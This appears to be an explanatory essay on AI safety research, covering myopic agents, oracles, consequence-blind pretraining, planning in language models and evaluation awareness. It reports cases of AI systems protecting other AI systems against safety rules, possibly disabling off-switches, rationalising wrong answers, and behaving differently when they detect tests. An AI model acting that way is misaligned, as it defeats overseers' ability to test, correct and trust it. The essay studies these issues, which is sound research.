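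An agent that is myopic in every respect can still have a bad goal. It could myopically pursue "do not press the button", and any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal. Knowing that an agent is myopic is therefore not enough to show that it is safe, although Xu and Hubinger thought training was unlikely to produce such contrived goals. The problems about copies and simulations are serious for an ideal optimizer, which follows every argument to its conclusion. They seem less pressing for a trained system, because training would penalize it whenever it gave up reward in the current episode because of such an argument.

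Xu and Hubinger suggested looking for a "dumb decision theory", a rule for choosing actions that ignores these arguments. An agent following it would always defect against copies of itself, never wonder which copy it was and never turn itself into a cleverer kind of agent. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* offers a candidate. An LCDT agent works out the effects of each action but assumes that its action won't change any other agent's decision or any later decision of its own.

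In one of the test problems, an agent doesn't know whether it is in training under an overseer or in real use. If it defects in training, it gets 1 and the run ends. If it waits and defects in real use, it gets 4. Many agents would cooperate at least some of the time, in the hope of reaching real use. An LCDT agent believes that cooperating can't influence the overseer, so it sees no point in waiting and defects straight away. This is meant to expose the problem while its makers can still correct it.

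LCDT has serious drawbacks. An LCDT agent can't even ask someone to open a door, because it assumes that asking would make no difference. It also needs a model of the world that marks which parts are agents. If it represented a person as a collection of mechanisms, none of which counted as an agent, LCDT wouldn't stop it from deceiving that person.

### Ngo's case against myopic training

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that short-sighted training might add little safety. A developer who rewards an agent only for its current action has to judge immediately how well that action will turn out. DeepMind could train its Go program, AlphaGo, by rewarding it for winning. Short-sighted training would have required DeepMind to know how good each move was, which Ngo thought would have delayed the program by years or decades.

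He also showed that the two kinds of training are closer than they look. Let M(s, a) be the supervisor's approval of action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. An agent that plans for the long term ranks actions in the same way if its reward at each step is:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose the best action scores 10 at every step and γ is 0.9. The equivalent reward is then 10 − 9 = 1 per step, and the discounted sum of an endless series of such rewards is 10 again. If planning ahead helps the far-sighted agent to collect its rewards, it also helps the myopic one to find the actions that its supervisor will approve. The equivalence fails if the agent can tamper with the reward signal, since a far-sighted agent then has much more reason to seek out the chance. Ngo doubted that an agent would stumble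 on such tampering during training.

He gave the example of an AI that writes a novel one paragraph at a time so that it can't manipulate anyone. The AI plans a bestseller that is also propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book, and so reads the propaganda and is swayed by it. Hiding the propaganda from the supervisor doesn't help much because, as Xu and Hubinger note, the supervisor would then be worse at predicting the consequences of writing the novel.

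One critic replied that approval is more forgiving than reward. If an agent tries to take over the world to collect more berries, a supervisor who sees this will disapprove, but a reward based on the number of berries will keep encouraging it. Ngo answered that a supervisor who approves of whatever leads to more berries will still encourage the agent to seek resources. They disagreed mainly about whether a supervisor can judge actions without predicting their results. The critic expected that a supervisor more capable than the agent could. Ngo replied that he had mainly been considering such supervisors already, and left the question open.

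Hubinger replied differently, saying that Ngo's argument doesn't cover imitation. When an agent learns to imitate its overseer, the training signal measures how far its answer is from the overseer's, and nobody judges the answer's consequences. Ngo called the point reasonable but didn't expect agents trained this way to be competitive with other agents.

### Far-sighted work by a short-sighted agent

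Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (November 2021) proposed a plan for making AI safe with existing machine-learning methods. The first step was to describe a simple, natural class of agents that could do everything people want from advanced AI but would never have a reason to deceive anyone. Hubinger thought myopic agents could be that class, and expected this step to be one of the easier ones.

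Yudkowsky compared the step to belling the cat, the part of the mice's plan that no mouse could carry out. He asked how a myopic system would design a nanosystem, a group of molecular machines that must produce particular effects over hours and days. He argued that making the system's parts short-sighted makes no difference, because transistors have no model of the future either, and the problem the whole system solves still requires looking ahead.

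Hubinger replied that his agent would think about the future as much as it needed to, but its goal would concern only its own output. His example was the goal of outputting whatever HCH would output. HCH ("humans consulting HCH") is an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of that person, who have copies of their own to help them. If HCH would output a nanosystem design, the agent has to work out how the design would behave, but only to match that output.

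Hubinger's idea is at least coherent, because an optimizer can reason about distant results without valuing them. For example, a chess program whose only goal is to name the move that a certain grandmaster would play has to look many moves ahead, because the grandmaster does. But if it predicts that the grandmaster will blunder, it names the blunder, whereas a program whose goal was to win would choose a better move.

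A commenter called TekhneMakre described Yudkowsky's position as a kind of conservation law: if an AI's plans succeed in having specifically chosen, far-reaching consequences, the AI must have reasoned about far-reaching consequences. Yudkowsky endorsed this, and Hubinger agreed with it too. It is compatible with Hubinger's claim, which was about a system's goals rather than what it has to reason about. They disagree about TekhneMakre's further claim that such reasoning is dangerous by default and tends to aim at the wrong consequences.

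Another commenter, dxu, tried to supply the missing step on Yudkowsky's behalf. dxu argued that an agent that imitates a process closely enough to reproduce its useful planning will also deceive people in any circumstances where the process would. An imitation too crude to reproduce the deception would probably fail to reproduce the planning as well. Hubinger answered that people should choose a process that wouldn't deceive them. They can't run HCH directly because it would be far too slow, and the agent is meant to be a fast substitute.

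He conceded that HCH was probably not capable enough. He suggested a stronger goal, which was to find the hypothesis with the highest product of HCH's plausibility judgement and fit to the data. In dxu's view, this only moved the problem back a step.

Edouard Harris restated the plan using the example of a trustworthy man called Bob. If people could run Bob's mind a million times faster, he would have a million years of thinking time per calendar year to look for a way to save the world. Since they can't, they train a model to imitate him. Yudkowsky replied that the world would end for other reasons long before anyone had a sufficiently faithful copy, and that imperfect copies doing vast amounts of work would kill everyone. Hubinger agreed that a model that merely behaved like Bob in training would be unsafe, since it might have quite different goals. His plan needed a model that was really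 trying to imitate Bob, and the later steps were supposed to provide ways to produce and recognize one.

Neither Hubinger nor Yudkowsky proved his case. Hubinger described a possible agent but not a way to train one. He cited LCDT as evidence that such agents can exist, but admitted that specifying what counts as an agent made LCDT more complicated than he would like. Yudkowsky gave good reasons to think that useful work on the world requires reasoning about distant consequences, but no one in the exchange showed that a system trained to reason this way will come to pursue some of those consequences. That might be true of most systems that training produces, and only experience with such systems could settle it.

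### A planner for imaginary worlds

Ngo and Yudkowsky had argued about a similar question in a written conversation that September. Ngo thought that systems trained mainly to make predictions could understand the world much better than people do while being much less inclined to act on it. He expected them to lack many of the mechanisms people use to pursue goals, because training would have done little to favor them.

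Yudkowsky replied that training a system to drive red cars very well also produces a system that could easily drive blue ones, because the two tasks have so much in common. He thought that difficult science and taking over the world had more in common than Ngo realized. He made an exception for mathematics, where he found it plausible that people could build a superhuman theorem prover that wasn't an agent. He said he would switch to that research at once if a machine-readable proof were enough to save the world. A system that studied only data collected by others, with no influence on what they collected, would be more dangerous than a theorem prover but perhaps less so than one that planned its own experiments.

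Later in the conversation, Ngo proposed a planner. People give it a description of a situation and a goal, and it returns a plan that would lead from one to the other. Ngo distinguished this planner, which isn't in the situation it plans for, from an agent trying to achieve goals in its own situation.

Yudkowsky accepted that such a system was possible in principle and would be somewhat less dangerous, but he doubted that training would produce it. A system trained to plan for hypothetical situations might not care only about those situations, just as evolution selected people for having descendants without making that their explicit aim. He added that a plan that would kill or corrupt its readers in an imaginary situation might do the same in a real one. And someone could describe the real world to the planner as its next hypothetical case, which would make it search for effective ways to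 change the real world without any change to the planner itself.

Nate Soares, who was moderating, pointed out that the planner still only describes plans, while an agent carries them out. But he thought the difference was only about one line of code, much like the difference between Karnofsky's tool and an agent.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argues that the danger comes from searching for powerful plans, whether or not the system doing the search makes any decisions. Suppose people ask a planner for the surest way to eliminate a disease, and it scores plans only by the number of cases left. A plan that kills everyone would get a perfect score. The planner can return this plan without having any preferences about the world, and limiting its ability to act directly doesn't protect people if they carry out the plan themselves.

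A planner without a stake has no reason to hide the flaw, so this danger differs from the one in the circumvention argument. People can reject the plan, change the scoring and ask again, but only if they notice that the plan is bad. That may be too hard if the plan is as complicated as one for a new kind of nanotechnology.

Ngo suggested training the planner to give only the broad outlines of its plans, so that the people carrying them out would receive less that might harm them. He agreed that the helpful and harmful parts of a plan are not different kinds of thing, and Yudkowsky compared the proposal to brewing a potion and keeping only the good parts. Ngo didn't show that a planner limited in this way could still do anything important. Yudkowsky said he had never had much luck explaining the deep patterns he thought science and taking over the world shared.

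By then GPT-3 existed. It could do a range of reasoning tasks without being much of an agent, which Ngo took as some evidence for his view. Yudkowsky thought it relied on a huge number of memorized, shallow patterns, and suspected that making such models larger would not by itself produce true general intelligence.

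## What changed when capable systems were trained to predict text?

Researchers who worked on counterfactual oracles and myopic agents began with an ideal optimizer and looked for a goal that didn't depend on what people did with its answers. Language model developers chose next-token prediction for a different reason, which was that existing documents supplied plentiful training data that was easy to get. That goal also turned out to be largely independent of how people used the model's output. Language models also gave people a capable system to run, copy and inspect, which nobody had when Yudkowsky and Karnofsky were arguing about tool AI.

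### Why pretraining doesn't reward steering

During pretraining, the training program scores the model's prediction of each token, then shows the model the document's actual token, whatever the model predicted. Researchers call this teacher forcing. The model's predictions never become part of the text, so they can't make the rest of it easier to predict.

Suppose a certain phrase is followed in 60% of documents by the token A and then one of four equally likely tokens, and in the other 40% by B and then always the same token. Text that contains B is easier to predict, so a system designed to make its predictions easier would favor having more of it.

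The cost of a prediction can be measured in bits. If the model gave the actual token a probability of p, that token costs log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 2 bits for a quarter. Let q be the probability that the model gives to A, and assume that it has already learned what follows A and what follows B. Its average cost for the two tokens together is:

cost = 0.6 × log₂(1/q) + 0.4 × log₂(1/(1 − q)) + 1.2

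The 1.2 is the average loss on the second token, which is 2 bits in the 60% of documents that contain A and zero in the others. It doesn't depend on q, because the first token has already determined the branch. The model can reduce only the loss on the first token, which is lowest, at 0.971 bits, when q matches the data at 0.6. The total is then 2.171 bits. A model that assigned 99% to B would lose about 6.6 bits on the first token whenever A appeared, for an average total of about 5.19. A model that assigned equal probability to A and B would average 2.2 bits, slightly more than one that matched the data.

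If the developers instead let the model write the continuation and scored it on how well it predicted its own text, it would always write B, followed by the token that always follows B, and its loss would be zero. The scoring formula is the same as before, but the model now produces the text it has to predict, so training rewards it for producing predictable text.

Pretraining on existing documents is consequence-blind, meaning that the effects of the system's outputs never influence the training signal. This weakens the first premise of the circumvention argument, that the system has a stake in what happens. A pretrained model might still acquire a stake, but anyone who thinks it has needs to explain how, because training never rewarded it for bringing about one future instead of another.

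Other parts of the development process can make training depend on the consequences of a model's predictions again. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* with a small prediction problem. A model had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction was zero for both. But whenever it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stopped varying at the next step. If the variance is 1, predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error at the current step and reduces it by 1 at the next.

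Models trained in the ordinary way, by adjusting them to reduce their present error, predicted zero and ignored the trick. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs several models side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Models that used the trick had lower errors when the loop compared them, so it copied them, and many runs ended with models that used it. The outer loop also made users' interests drift faster and further in a simulated news recommender. To prevent these effects, Krueger and colleagues moved the models between copies of the environment, so that no model benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked in the small problems but not in the recommender.

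A company could make the same mistake by training several models on fixed text and then releasing whichever kept users talking longest. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines a stricter standard, consequence-invariant training, that would rule this out. Under this standard, the training objective, the rule for updating the model and the rule for choosing between saved versions must not favour a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of deploying it. Developers may still record those effects and include them as ordinary data in a later training run.

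That allowance matters now that language models write much of the new text. If a model writes an article and its successor trains on it, the successor is still predicting a finished document, and nothing rewards the older model for having written something predictable. But what the successor should learn from text by such a similar system is less clear, and the assumption that the data are independent of the model becomes harder to defend. Today's assistants are also trained further after this stage, and *AI Safety* (2026) contrasts consequence-invariant training with the training of current frontier models, which it says rewards predictions for their downstream effects.

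### Thinking ahead without steering

People often called pretraining myopic because a language model predicts one token at a time. The accuracy of that description depends on which of the word's three senses they meant.

Pretraining rewards only the prediction of the next token, but a model can predict that token better by considering what comes after it. In the discussion *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a researcher who had worked on a study of Anthropic's model Claude gives the example of the question "What do you call someone who studies the stars?" Claude answers "An astronomer". To predict "An" rather than "A", it has to work out that the following word will begin with a vowel. Looking further ahead also helps, for instance when the next token is the first word of a proof.

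Pretraining can train a model to prepare for later predictions as well as make the current one. Developers train the model to reduce its total error over a whole stretch of text, and in a transformer, the usual kind of network, the computation at each position can use intermediate results from earlier positions. Reducing an error at the twentieth token can therefore change what the network computes at the fifth. A network with limited capacity may do slightly worse on an easy token because it is using some of its computation there to prepare for a harder one later.

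But preparing for a token is different from influencing which token arrives. In the example with A and B, the network can use the first position to prepare for whatever might come second, which may well improve its score. Giving B a higher probability than the data support still doesn't improve the score.

So pretraining is myopic only in that it is consequence-blind. This is the sense that matters for the circumvention argument, since a system can compute a lot about the future without having any reason to change it. How far ahead language models look is more relevant to the third premise, ability, because a model that can plan without writing its plan down would be harder to supervise if it did acquire a stake in what happens.

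### How much do they prepare?

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) compared ordinary language models with "myopic" ones that couldn't learn to prepare for later tokens. In the myopic models, later positions could still read the results of earlier ones, but errors at later positions no longer changed how the network computed those results. If an ordinary network does much better than a myopic one, it must be doing some early computation specifically for later use, which they call pre-caching. If the two do equally well, the computations that help with the present token are also the ones that help later, which they call the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

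They first invented a task in which preparation ought to pay. At each position n the network receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and has to output:

yₙ = zₙ × [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) × xₙ

When the switch is off, the network repeats the current number. When it is on, the network needs the sines of the previous ten numbers, which are hard to compute all at once. It does better if it computes and stores each number's sine as the number arrives, even though that sine doesn't help with the answer at that position.

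Ordinary two-layer networks learned to do this. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. With p at 0.3, the ordinary network's error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic network. Even with p at 0.01, when about 90% of the stored sines are never needed, the ordinary network's error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic one. The sine of the current number could also be recovered from the ordinary network's intermediate results with a simple linear formula.

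Preparation made much less difference on real text. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million short sequences. The average prediction error (cross-entropy) was 3.28 for the ordinary version, 3.40 for the myopic version, and 5.33 for a version that couldn't read earlier positions at all. Reading earlier text therefore reduced the error by about 2.05, and only 0.12 of that came from training the earlier computations to be useful later.

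They also checked whether the ordinary model was giving up accuracy on the next token to help predict later ones. They trained another network that took its record of the earlier text from the finished ordinary model, so it could use all its own computation for the next token. Its error was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. Small language models therefore mostly computed what was useful for the next token, and later predictions reused it.

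However, the gap grew with model size. Wu and colleagues ran the comparison on the Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that pre-caching was no longer negligible in the largest ones. This evidence is a little weaker because they didn't have enough data to train the larger models from scratch, so they started from ordinary pretrained versions. But the trend agrees with most of what researchers have since found by looking inside larger models.

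### Rhymes and accountants

The best-known example of planning comes from Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" (recounted in Maar, Paperno and colleagues, *What's the plan?*, 2026). They found internal activity that represented "rabbit" before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed it, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so the planned word had affected the words leading up to it as well as the rhyme. The evidence was a small number of examples from a model that outsiders couldn't inspect.

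Maar and colleagues looked for the same effect in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including versions that had only been pretrained. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity on first lines with one rhyme and on first lines with another, then added that difference at a single token near the end of a new first line. One model normally followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with this change it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

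They also took second lines that the models had written, removed the last word, hid the first line and asked the model to complete the second. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. The researchers concluded that implicit planning is universal in language models and begins at a smaller scale than people had thought.

Two other studies give reasons to read this cautiously. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter test for planning. An internal representation must cause the model both to produce a later word and to choose earlier words that fit it. They tested Qwen-3 models on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always continued with "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" when the coming word needed it, and had active features for "accountant"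 before it had written the article.

Switching those features off made the correct "an" less likely. When a model had failed, making the features five times stronger raised the probability of the right article, including in the less reliable models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In a similar task with verbs, getting the number right did not guarantee the right verb, and smaller models could compute that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

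The same models did poorly on couplets, which required looking much further ahead. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for a rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with a new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the new second line didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the old one did. When they removed the last word of each line and kept the features changed, the model supplied the new rhyme equally often after both lines. They concluded that even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely plans several tokens ahead.

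Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished information that a model contains from information that it uses. They examined the internal states of three families of models at the line break in a couplet. In the largest models, a simple linear formula could predict the coming rhyme from that state. On ordinary prose, the same method predicted words eight tokens ahead no better than general word frequency did.

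They then ran each model on one couplet while replacing its internal state at the line break with the state from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the second lines switched to the other rhyme. The replacement had almost no effect on the other models, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Those models kept using the last word of the first line throughout the second line, and replacing the state at that word did change the rhyme.

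This suggests a simpler explanation for part of what Maar and colleagues found. Their adjustment worked most consistently at the last word of the first line, and changing a model's representation of that word is a bit like giving it a different first line. The second line will then have a different rhyme, and perhaps different words in the middle, whether or not the model planned the ending in advance. Their test with the first line hidden does suggest some planning, but the effect, though better than chance, may be small.

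How far ahead a model looks also seems to depend on the task it has learned. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that when a model trained on an artificial grammar was about to produce a token, its computation contained information mainly about the next few tokens. In models that had to find paths through a network, the computation also contained a good deal of information about later steps, even when the models were trained only to predict the next token.

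All these models except Haiku are fairly small by 2026 standards, and it would be unwise to rely on their short planning horizons as a safeguard. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing reduces the pressure to plan, because a model that predicts the wrong article ("a" instead of "an") still gets the right one from the document. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its own mistakes, which may increase the pressure to plan.

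### Answers in ordinary language

Language models also changed what people could expect from an oracle. In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that getting an oracle to give understandable answers was a problem as hard as AI itself. This was reasonable at the time, because an ideal optimizer's knowledge could take any form, and somebody would have had to write a translation from that form into human concepts. Yudkowsky had raised the same difficulty about AIXI.

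Language models largely solve this problem, because they learn from what people write. If a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, somebody has to specify for an optimizer that killing the patient doesn't count. A language model will normally discuss affordable treatments without anyone defining "get rid of" for it, because its training text shows how people use such sentences and what sort of reply they expect. Yudkowsky was right that a machine can't determine what the programmers meant from the physics alone, but a language model also learns from human conversation.

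This doesn't make the answers true, and an explanation in clear English may not describe how the model reached its answer. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. A reader of such an explanation is in roughly the position Yudkowsky predicted for users of a tool too complicated to check, although there may be no intent to mislead.

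Fluency also makes the fourth premise, that the channel is rich enough, easier to satisfy. The 2012 paper considered limiting an oracle to a few bits per answer. People now ask language models detailed questions about work and health and read whole pages of their output. If a model did have a stake in the outcome, it would have a far better channel than the single text terminal of the early boxing debates.

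### From thought experiments to tests

Vinge's imaginary prisoner had years to study its masters, but a language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless its developers supply a memory. Its parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so each new conversation starts from the same stored file. Testers can start a thousand copies in a simulated office, offer each a way round some restriction, delete them afterwards, and repeat the test with one detail changed. The containment question therefore changed from whether intelligent systems in general would get round their restrictions to whether a given model would get out of a given box.

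In the earlier example, an oracle gained by manipulating its users only if its chance of success was above 90%, and nobody in 2012 could say what that chance would be. Testers can now estimate both how often a model attempts something and how often it succeeds. If they see no attempts in 1,000 independent runs, they can be 95% confident that the true rate in that situation is below about 0.3%. A rate just under 0.3% would still produce nearly 3,000 attempts in a million uses.

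Test runs also have to resemble real use. Ma and Rui got their figure of 63% from 100 samples, but these came from only five pairs of prompts, and the results for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. They therefore gave a wide margin of error, from 48% to 78%. A containment test that runs one scenario a thousand times has the same weakness, because the model may behave quite differently in another scenario. The result also applies only to the model tested, and only if that model behaves in the test as it would in real use.

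Testers can examine a model's internal states as well as its behaviour. In the couplet experiments, researchers reran a model with a single internal state replaced, which nobody can do with a human prisoner. A developer who suspects that a model is refusing a task for a reason other than the one it gives can, at least in principle, look for that reason inside the model, remove it and see whether the refusal disappears. This is much harder for a complicated motive than for a rhyme, and Hanna and Ameisen say that monitoring hidden planning is still a significant technical challenge.

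For oracles, the main change was that standard training now provided the incentive Armstrong and O'Rorke wanted. Their counterfactual oracle earned a reward only when nobody read its answer. In pretraining, the program scores every prediction against a document that the prediction can't affect, as if every answer were erased. The loss in bits is also a proper scoring rule, which is why matching the data was the best strategy in the example with A and B. A language model also gets feedback on every token, whereas a counterfactual oracle might get it on one answer in a thousand.

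A language model learns to predict text, so if most documents repeat a mistake, the best prediction repeats it too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that even an oracle that only answers questions affects the world, because people act on its answers.

Researchers have also moved the restriction into the training stage. Bengio and colleagues describe earlier oracle research as an attempt to contain an already complete superintelligence. They propose to train the system in containment, so that it is unlikely to develop preferences in the first place. This would have made little sense for a machine whose makers wrote down its utility function, since it would have had preferences from the start.

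Researchers could test myopia by checking whether a short-sighted training signal produced short-sighted behaviour. Krueger and colleagues had an agent repeatedly play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowered its present reward but raised its next one, much like leaving the button alone in the test that Xu and Hubinger described a year later. The agent's discount factor was zero, so it should always have defected. But some learning methods, including population-based training and Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, produced agents that cooperated with their future selves.

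Wu and colleagues measured how much performance a language model loses when it is myopic, meaning that everything it computes at a given position serves the prediction of the next token. They suggested that such networks might be safer or easier to interpret. The drop in performance was small at the size of GPT-2, but it grows with scale. Myopia restricts how a network prepares for later tokens. If systems are dangerous because they have a stake in the future, a developer might do better to focus on keeping the training consequence-blind.

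### Goals that nobody rewarded

A consequence-blind objective doesn't determine what goals the trained network will have, or whether it will have any. Two networks could give the same predictions on every training document, even if one simply predicts and the other has a goal of its own and predicts accurately because it has worked out that doing so will get it deployed. Both would receive the same score on every token, so developers couldn't use the score to tell them apart.

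Training seems less likely to produce the scheming network. Its goal doesn't improve its training score, and the machinery for pursuing that goal takes up capacity that could have gone into prediction. But a good predictor of human writing has to model people who make plans and deceive each other, so it may already contain much of that machinery. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges the concern that agentic behaviour could emerge unexpectedly, even though it proposes a system explicitly trained to be non-agentic.

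Bengio and colleagues respond to the objection by arguing that a predictor would need to make many coordinated errors to cause serious harm, that such predictors are rare at every level of accuracy, and that consequence-invariant training gives no signal towards them. They prove that if these claims hold, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is small. The rarity is an assumption supported by argument, and nobody has measured it in a large network. The proof also concerns a specially designed predictor rather than an ordinary language model.

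Ordinary pretraining poses a more immediate problem because it teaches a model to continue text written by people who want things. *AI Safety* suggests that imitation of human drives could explain why some AI systems have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, even though this didn't serve the goals their users had set. A model that has learned how frightened people behave could disable its off-switch even if its training never rewarded survival.

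## How well do language models recognise their own situation?

A model that had learned a goal from human writing would still have to know about a restriction before it could plan how to get around it. The circumvention argument was based on the assumption that a system would have this knowledge, but researchers can measure it in language models.

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is, how its developers trained it and what circumstances it is in. The most studied part is evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. Developers learn much less about real use from 1,000 test runs without an escape attempt if the model knew that all 1,000 were tests. Many safety tests today are small versions of the virtual world that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered, and they share the weakness that the AI may realise it is being tested.

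### Telling tests from real use

The first signs were anecdotes. In 2024 Claude 3 Opus speculated during a task that someone might be testing whether it was paying attention. The following year, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers that it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening, as Nolan reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025).

Systematic measurement began at about the same time. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier efforts. The Situational Awareness Dataset (2024) covered seven components of situational awareness, and one of its tasks was to say whether a short text came from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025) concentrated on that task, showing nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

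AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Suppose a model answers five questions about each transcript, and the transcript's score is the share of answers that were "test". Three tests score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and two real conversations score 0.6 and 0.2. The test scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a test and a real conversation (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

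Li and colleagues built a newer collection of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and measured how well 12 models could tell the two apart. The AUROC ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores rose with each release from Anthropic (0.76, 0.88, 0.89), OpenAI (0.78, 0.80, 0.83) and Google (0.76, 0.87). Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Anthropic's improvement is partly due to model size, because Haiku is its small model, but the other two companies' scores also rose.

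These differences are small enough that the method of measurement matters. Needham and colleagues picked five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model. They used a fifth of the transcripts to find which set of up to five questions, from a list of 20, best brought out that model's ability. They found that using a fixed set could lower a model's AUROC by as much as 0.08, more than the gain from OpenAI's oldest model to its newest.

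The other confound was which AI took part in the real conversations. When six models judged each other's conversations with users, all of them rated Claude's the most natural. The average "test" score was 0.41 for conversations with Claude, 0.53 for GPT and 0.60 for Gemini, although all of these conversations were real. A researcher who compares tests of one company's model with real conversations from another's may therefore be measuring a difference in writing style. Having the judging model rewrite the last few messages didn't remove the effect. Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations from the same family of models or, if that isn't possible, adjusting the scores slightly towards what that family's conversations would have received. The range from 0.76 to 0.89 was calculated before this adjustment.

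The mix of transcripts also makes the task easier than it sounds. About three-quarters of the tests were chats, compared with 56% of the real conversations, so a program that labelled every chat a test and every agent session real would have an AUROC of about 0.60. Many of the test chats were short questions and answers, and a multiple-choice exam question is much easier to recognise as a test than a scenario staged to look like ordinary work.

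Even imperfect recognition could undermine a test. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it is confident that it is in real use, and only then, and that it mistakes just 1% of tests for real use. Testers would see misbehaviour in 1% of runs. If the model's scores for tests and for real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, users would see it in about 9% of conversations at an AUROC of 0.76, and about 28% at an AUROC of 0.89. This example illustrates what those AUROCs would allow, and nothing in the EvalDetectBench results suggests that any model behaves this way.

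Models can also give different answers about the same transcript depending on the question. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind certain software and office tasks, it almost always said that someone wanted the work done, but when they asked where the same transcripts came from, it usually said a test. Both answers are reasonable, since these benchmarks use realistic work. It is hard to say which belief, if either, would guide the model during the task.

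### Asking the model and waiting for it to say

EvalDetectBench measures how well a model can recognise a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on what the model recognises unprompted, reasoning that a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it spontaneously. They also assume that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has compared recognition on request with what models mention unprompted. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe its method, in which a model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI laboratory and researchers watch for sabotage of safety research. AISI's results for Claude Opus 4.6 appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model:

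| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Identifies a single test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentions being tested without being asked | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The rise from 12.5% to 45.5% on single tests makes the improvement look larger than it probably was. A model that says "test" more readily will identify more single tests, even if it also makes more false alarms. That readiness doesn't help with a pair, because the model has to choose one. Among the older models, Sonnet 4.5 identified slightly more single tests than Opus 4.5 but did worse on pairs. The rise from 72% to 80% on pairs is better evidence of how much recognition improved.

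The fall from 11.0% to 2.3% is not reassuring in itself, because models apparently don't always mention what they notice. In its own investigation of Opus 4.6, Anthropic found high rates of awareness that the model did not put into words, and concluded that it was good at recognising tests but "not consistently forthright" about doing so.

How often a model mentions a test also depends on the test. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that early versions of Opus 4.6 explicitly mentioned testing very often. It declined to give a formal assessment because its results would have been little evidence either way. AISI had also worked with an early version for three days, and later confirmed that its findings seemed representative of the final model. The rates have not fallen steadily since. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more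 than earlier models had.

AISI found no sabotage by Opus 4.6. That is some evidence of good behaviour, but AISI warned that the model might behave differently if it had a real opportunity for sabotage.

### Awareness inside the model

If models don't reliably mention what they notice, researchers can try to read it from the models' internal states. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) did this in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* for six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They compared each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt said the model was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference gave them a direction in the model's internal space. They then tested whether this direction separated new prompts from real conversations from those in an honesty benchmark.

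At the best layer of each network, a direction in the model's internal state separated benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet on the honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model thought it was being tested. Real conversations and benchmark questions also differ in style, which may explain some of the separation. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed a model's internal state towards the "evaluator" side, the model mentioned being tested more often, so the direction is at least partly related to being tested.

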